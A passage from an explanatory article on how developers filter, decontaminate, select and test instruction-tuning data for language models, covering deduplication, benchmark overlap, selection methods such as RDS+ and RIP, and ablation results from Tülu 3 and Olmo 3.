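which settles at about 4.2%. If only a tenth of the data are real, it settles at 1.8%. Fresh human data therefore limit the loss but don't remove it.

Lambert argues that collapse mostly affects models trained on unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model. Developers can largely avoid it by mixing in human data, using several generators, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. Leading developers already use synthetic data on a large scale.

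Filters can remove repeated prompts but can't add kinds of prompts that are missing. Using several generators helps only if they have different gaps, and models are often alike. Feuer and Hegde found that answers from more than 50 models were unusually similar, and that mixing answers from different models brought no benefit. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that different models' texts were about equally varied in meaning, and all were somewhat less varied than people's. Both results concern answers, but if models' prompts are also alike, adding another generator will do less to preserve rare requests than adding new prompts from users.

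## How are prompts filtered, and how is a dataset tested?

Developers filter prompts with a series of checks that take little computation, looking for duplicates, unsuitable text and overlap with tests. They then label the remaining prompts and balance the sources. Automatic methods for picking the best examples often do worse than a random sample, especially once developers account for the computation these methods need. Developers test a dataset by training models with and without the part they want to evaluate. The results can still be misleading if the test resembles the training data more than actual use.

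### Duplicates, language, safety and personal details

Deleting exact copies usually comes first because it is cheap and leaves less text for the later steps. To find near copies, developers can compare the short phrases in two prompts:

Jaccard similarity = phrases in both prompts / phrases in either prompt.

Two 20-word prompts that differ only in the last word share 17 of their 19 distinct three-word phrases, for a similarity score of 0.89. If they differ only in a word in the middle, they share 15 of 21, for a score of 0.71. With a threshold of 0.8, the software drops one of the prompts in the first case and keeps both in the second. Checking every pair among a million prompts would take about 500 billion comparisons, so developers often use MinHash, which shortens each prompt to a list of numbers and estimates the similarity of two prompts from how many of their numbers match.

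Removing duplicates also changes the prompt distribution. If a thousand people send the same request, keeping one copy understates how common it is. A developer who wants the data to match actual use should therefore check, before deleting copies, whether they came from many people or from one script, which would make the request look more common than it is.

The next filters remove text in the wrong language or of poor quality. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues dropped examples with unclear licenses, unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition or mentions of other model developers. They also dropped reasoning with too many Chinese characters, probably because Chinese models had written much of it.

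Safety filters need more care because harmful prompts are also used to teach a model to refuse. Patel and colleagues removed harmful queries with OpenAI's moderation service, which suited a dataset of ordinary questions and answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the Allen Institute's earlier recipe, instead includes about 111,000 safety prompts, or 12% of its instruction data. Without them, the model's average score on safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores hardly changed.

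Pattern matching can find email addresses and phone numbers, but finding names usually takes a model. Redacting these details can create new duplicates. Two requests for a reference letter that differ only in the person's name become identical once a placeholder replaces the name, so it makes sense to remove duplicates again after redaction.

### Comparing training prompts with test items

Decontamination removes training items that overlap with the tests used to evaluate the model, so that it can't score well by remembering them. Under the *Tulu 3* rule, a word in a test item matches if it belongs to an eight-word phrase that also appears in the training prompt. If more than half of the words match, the two items overlap. (The software counts tokens, but words are easier to follow.)

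Suppose a test contains this 24-word problem: "A farmer has 12 crates of apples and each crate holds 30 apples. If 45 apples are rotten, how many good apples are left?"

| Training prompt | Matching words | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The same text with 15 crates instead of 12 | 20 of 24 (83%) | Remove |
| The same text with all three numbers changed | 9 of 24 (38%) | Keep |
| "An orchard packs 30 apples into each of 12 boxes, then throws away 45 bad ones. How many remain?" | 0 of 24 | Keep |

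The paraphrase has the same numbers and the same answer, 315, but shares no eight-word phrase with the original. Matching on shorter phrases would catch more altered copies, but it would also flag more unrelated prompts.

Recipes differ in which messages they check for test items. The Tülu 3 team checked only the users' messages, because developers often replace the answers. Chang and colleagues searched every message in a conversation for about 20 evenly spaced phrases from each test item. This also catches a test question that appears only in an answer.

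Stock phrases cause false matches, so Ettinger and colleagues ignored wording unrelated to the task and mathematical phrases that were mostly single symbols. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical models, describes flagging any example that shares even one eight-word phrase with a test, then aligning the two texts to filter out incidental matches.

The Tülu 3 team treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the items in any test. If the team had reserved that test for the final evaluation, they dropped the whole dataset. If they had used the test during development, they dropped the dataset only if the model didn't need it, and otherwise removed just the matching examples. The table also includes figures from *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes another family of open models.

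| Recipe | Dataset | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | NuminaMath-TIR (mathematics) | 11.3% |
| Tülu 3 | WildChat conversations with GPT-4 | 5.4% |
| Tülu 3 | Evol CodeAlpaca (programming) | 3.5% |
| Tülu 3 | WildGuardMix (safety) | 1.1% |
| Apertus 1.5 | EuroBlocks (multilingual) | 17.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 | Magpie prompts in SmolTalk2 | 0.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 | African languages | 0% |

Finding no phrases shared with a test set doesn't prove that a dataset is clean, since a translated test question shares no phrases with the original. Repeated decontamination slightly lowered Tülu 3's scores during development. The drop may come from losing both an unfair advantage and some useful examples.

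### Equivalent problems in different words

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data for items that teach the solution to a test item in different words. Software found the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, and a model judged which were equivalent.

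They found equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python tasks, and for 76% of a set of competitive programming problems from the website CodeForces. Olmo 3's own filter would have removed only 0.1% of the equivalents for MBPP and 5.8% of those for CodeForces. Combining all the standard methods they tried would have removed 0.6% and 10.9%.

To measure the effect, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 86–88%. The score on a related detective test stayed at about 28%, which suggests that the model had learned MuSR's kind of problem without becoming better at reasoning generally. But guessing would score about 24% there, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

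A more realistic experiment replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than models trained on ordinary examples alone.

These gains aren't always misleading. Training on equivalents of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise for beginners. Removing everything equivalent to it from the training data would remove some programming basics. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test from the same field alongside each main test. If only the main score rises, the model may have learned little beyond that test.

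A developer who wants to remove paraphrases can compare texts by meaning. The Tülu 3 team tried this and gave up because the method couldn't distinguish paraphrases from prompts that were merely on the same subject. Spiesberger and colleagues had a similar problem. Even among their closest matches, 15% to 40% weren't equivalent.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a contamination filter in which a model judge makes the final decision. The filter compares training prompts with test questions by measuring shared phrases of 8 and 13 words and by comparing the meaning of overlapping chunks of text. It picks the highest-scoring training prompts for each test question. If the similarity in meaning is at least 0.75 or the phrase overlap is at least 0.5, Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts, labels the match and rates its severity. The developers remove the training item if the label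 indicates contamination and the severity is 3 or more.

### Topic, difficulty and balance

Ettinger and colleagues sorted prompts by topic, using the categories from OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use. They removed or reduced WildChat prompts that didn't suit their model, such as requests for images and excessive greetings. Before training the larger version of the reasoning model, they removed more irrelevant prompts, along with answers in which the model said another company had made it. This cut the instruction data by 14,552 examples, or 0.6%. Nearly half of those came from WildChat, which lost 8% of its examples.

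Deleting every request for a picture from the training data leaves a text model without practice at explaining that it can't make one, and people may still ask. The training data for both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 includes CoCoNot, a dataset about when not to comply. Its categories include requests the model can't support.

A prompt's difficulty depends on the model being trained. In the reinforcement learning method used for Olmo 3, the model answers each prompt several times and learns from the differences between the rewards. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt, and Ettinger and colleagues discard that group of answers. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, eight independent attempts all get the same result less than 1% of the time. If it has a 95% chance, this happens 66% of the time. Developers therefore need to update difficulty labels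 as the model improves.

To balance the dataset, developers then limit how many prompts they take from the largest sources. The Tülu 3 team started with 23.3 million prompts, of which 22 million (94%) came from OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics collection. It kept 50,000 of those, and 100,000 of the 241,000 prompts from WildChat. The final instruction dataset had 939,344 examples.

### Selecting examples for a target task

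Filtering and balancing can still leave millions of examples. Selection methods rank them by how much they should help with a target task, using a small set of sample questions and answers called a query set.

LESS, which Xia and colleagues published in 2024, estimates how training on one example would change the model's errors on another. If g(d) is the gradient of the loss on a training example d, and g(v) is the gradient on a query v, a small training step on d changes the loss on v by about

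−(step size) × g(v) · g(d).

Suppose a model has two weights and g(v) is (3, 1). An example with gradient (2, −1) has a dot product of 5 with g(v), so training on it should lower the loss on the query. An example with gradient (−1, 2) has a dot product of −1, so training on it should raise the loss slightly. LESS first trains a small set of added weights on a random part of the pool, then scores every example using gradients from three points in that training.

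RDS+ replaces gradients with the model's internal representations. It comes from Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. The base model reads each example, prompt and answer together, and produces a vector hᵢ for each token i. RDS+ averages them:

example vector = Σ wᵢ × hᵢ, where wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

and L is the number of tokens. With four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens count for more because each vector reflects only the text up to that point. The score is the cosine similarity between a training example's vector and a query's. The software then goes through the queries in turn, taking the best remaining match for each, until it has enough examples.

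Selecting examples for each task in turn matters when one dataset has to serve several tasks. Similarity scores for GSM8K were consistently higher than those for chat prompts, so averaging the scores across tasks favored mathematics. Selecting for each task in turn gave an average result of 50.9, compared with 47.9 for averaging the scores.

The answers helped more than the prompts in finding good matches. Calculating the vectors from the prompts alone lowered the average from 46.4 to 43.2, while using the answers alone lowered it to 45.1. The base model that selected the data also didn't have to be the one being trained, so a developer can use a small model to choose data for a large one.

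### Selection compared with random choice

Instead of using a selection method, a developer could choose examples at random and use the saved computation for more training. Ivison and colleagues tested nine methods on a pool of 5.8 million examples and on a random 200,000 of them. The table gives averages over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, reading and chat. The first two columns show results with 10,000 examples selected separately for each test, and the last shows results with 326,000 examples selected for all seven together.

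| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million | One dataset for all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal shares from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Similarity, using a separate embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Examples with middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Examples with the highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD (how much the prompt helps predict the answer) | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
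| Tülu 2's mixture, chosen by people | – | – | 49.5 |

Several methods did worse with the larger pool, although it contained everything in the smaller one. This can happen if a method ranks corrupted examples highest. If 0.5% of all examples are corrupted, a pool of 200,000 contains 1,000 of them, which make up a tenth of the 10,000 selected examples. A pool of 5.8 million contains 29,000, so all 10,000 selected examples are corrupted.

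Even with random selection, results depend on whether the sources are balanced. Sampling the pool without balancing them scored 44.5 in the last column, three points lower than taking an equal share from each source. More than 70% of the pool came from one collection, Open Orca.

Ivison and colleagues also estimated the cost for a pool of P examples, of which D go into training. In common units, random selection costs 12D, RDS+ costs 4P + 12D and LESS costs 18P + 12D. With 10,000 examples from the full pool, RDS+ therefore takes about 195 times as much computation as random selection, and LESS would take about 870 times as much. The team didn't run LESS on the full pool because it couldn't afford to. (The estimate for RDS+ seems to include two readings of the pool where one should be enough, so it may be too high.)

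Ivison and colleagues reply that the extra computation is worthwhile once the selected dataset is large. A model trained on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+ matched one trained on the whole pool, with about 40% of the computation. Below that size, random selection gave better results for the same total computation.

Much of RDS+'s advantage depends on knowing which tests will be used for scoring. In the main results, its queries came from those same tests. When the queries were WildChat prompts, its average fell to 47.8, almost the same as for balanced random selection. RDS+ also did worse than the Tülu 2 mixture on chat, with 45.6 on AlpacaEval compared with 54.4. Its higher average came largely from GSM8K.

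*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) improves the representations with CRDS, which reduces the number of dimensions in the vectors. With 70,000 or 100,000 examples selected from a pool of 2 million, the better version of CRDS scored 1.4 to 1.5 points higher than RDS+ and 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than training on the full pool. RDS+ therefore scored slightly lower than training on the full pool in this comparison.

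### Rejecting prompts by their worst answers

Yu and colleagues introduced RIP (Rejecting Instruction Preferences) in 2025 to filter prompts without a query set. They assumed that a bad prompt leads to poor and inconsistent answers. A model answers each prompt several times, a reward model scores the answers, and the developer keeps the prompt only if the worst answer scores fairly high and the gap between the best and worst scores is small.

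Suppose the answers to "Explain how a bill becomes law in Canada" score 7.1, 6.8, 6.5 and 6.2. The worst answer is still good and the gap between the best and worst is 0.9, so the filter keeps the prompt. The answers to "make it better like before" score 6.9, 4.0, 2.5 and 0.8, because it's unclear what "it" refers to. The gap is 6.1, so the filter removes the prompt.

Most of the work is generating and scoring the answers, which developers can reuse as preference pairs. But a model can also give one excellent answer and several bad ones to a hard mathematics problem, so the rule may remove difficult prompts along with vague ones. The worst answer's score is hard to compare across prompts if the reward model was trained only on pairs, because Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

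RIP appears to conflict with other findings. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the rejected answers made little difference to DPO, and note that earlier researchers disagreed about whether large or moderate gaps in quality between the chosen and rejected answers work best. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately created large gaps in Olmo 3's pairs and left the rejected answers unfiltered.

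These results are compatible if the gaps have different causes. In Olmo 3's pairs, the gap comes from the difference between a strong model and a weak one. In RIP, all the answers come from one model, so a large gap can suggest that the prompt is unclear. Pan and colleagues changed the answers but kept the prompts fixed, so their experiment doesn't test whether RIP removes the right prompts.

### Training with and without one source

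An ablation measures what a data source contributes by training the same model without it. The Tülu 3 team removed one group of data at a time from the instruction data for its 8-billion-parameter model. One group, "persona data", consists of synthetic prompts for mathematics, coding and following exact instructions.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
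| Everything | 12.4 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 7.5 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 12.4 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Without persona data | 13.5 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 93.9 |
| Without mathematics data | 12.0 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 93.5 |

WildChat made up only about a tenth of the examples, but removing it cut the chat score by 40%. To interpret smaller changes, developers need to know how much scores vary by chance. This model's average score ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 across five runs with different random seeds, so the drop to 58.9 without WildChat is probably real. The 70-billion-parameter model's average ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across three seeds, so a one-point drop for that model could easily be due to chance.

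Removing one source can also hide its value when another source covers the same skill. Persona prompts made up about two-thirds of Tülu 3's mathematics examples, yet removing them lowered the MATH score by only 1.4 points and didn't lower the GSM8K score. Removing all the mathematics data lowered MATH by 8 points and GSM8K by 12. The first result shows only that the remaining mathematics data could largely replace the persona prompts, not that synthetic mathematics is useless.

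Ettinger and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting with 100,000 reasoning examples and adding up to 100,000 from one source at a time. Adding WildChat and OpenAssistant raised the average from 39.2 to 44.2. Adding persona prompts for exact instructions raised it to 45.9 and doubled the IFEval score, but lowered the HumanEval score from 35.4 to 25.0. Each addition also made the dataset larger, so a fairer baseline would include an equal number of extra reasoning examples.

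### When a test has the same skew as the data

In the Tülu 3 ablation, removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19 points. That drop is weaker evidence for keeping the data than it looks, because the team had generated the persona prompts for exact instructions from the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests, such as a required number of paragraphs. The team therefore also built IFEval-OOD, which tests 52 other constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji.

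| Training data | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.8 | 17.6 |
| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 |

The persona data made no measurable difference on the new constraints. It had taught the model to handle the listed constraints, but not to follow exact instructions in general. A developer who ran only the first test would have approved the dataset for a skill it hadn't improved. In *Tulu 3*, other companies' models also scored far lower on the new test than on IFEval, so the problem isn't limited to this recipe.

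A chat test can mislead in the same way. Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ to pick 939,000 examples from the Tülu 3 pool, with queries from Arena-Hard, a test of difficult chat prompts. The resulting model had the highest score in the comparison on AlpacaEval, a chat test, at 84.5. But its average over all seven tests was 67.3, the lowest for any of the five datasets, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection. On SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, it scored 66.3, compared with 87.4 for random selection.

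### Held-out users, reward models and human review

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from users who had none in the training data, which keeps near copies of training prompts out of the test set. If one user sent 100 prompts based on the same template and a developer randomly assigned 10% of all prompts to the test set, about ten of that user's prompts would end up there, and about 90 near copies would be in the training data.

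The Tülu 3 team paired its development tests with held-out tests of the same skills, and didn't look at the held-out scores while building the model. Between SFT and the finished 8-billion-parameter model, the score on MATH rose by 12 points, but the score on DeepMind Mathematics, the held-out test, rose by only 3. The team thinks the gain was smaller mainly because the model had learned to write answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, as in MATH, even where this was unnecessary on DeepMind Mathematics. This interfered with the model's reasoning and with the software that extracted its answers.

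*RewardBench 2* found that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best assistant. Suppose 80% of the pairs in a test are easy to judge and 20% are close. Reward model A is right on 95% of the easy pairs and 50% of the close ones, or 86% overall. Reward model B is right on 88% and 70%, or 84.4% overall. A scores higher, but B may be more useful in RLHF, where a good model increasingly produces answers that are close in quality. A developer comparing preference datasets should therefore also train the assistant with each one and compare the answers.

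People can catch problems that no test covers. The Tülu 3 team read through each public dataset before using it, and Ettinger and colleagues wrote their own set of questions to check the effect of their filters. They report that topic filtering improved the model's behavior but give no score. Reviews are more informative when the examples are chosen at random. If reviewers read 300 random examples and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dataset's examples have one. To judge a filter, reviewers can compare answers from a model trained on the filtered data and one trained on the unfiltered data, without knowing which model wrote which answer.
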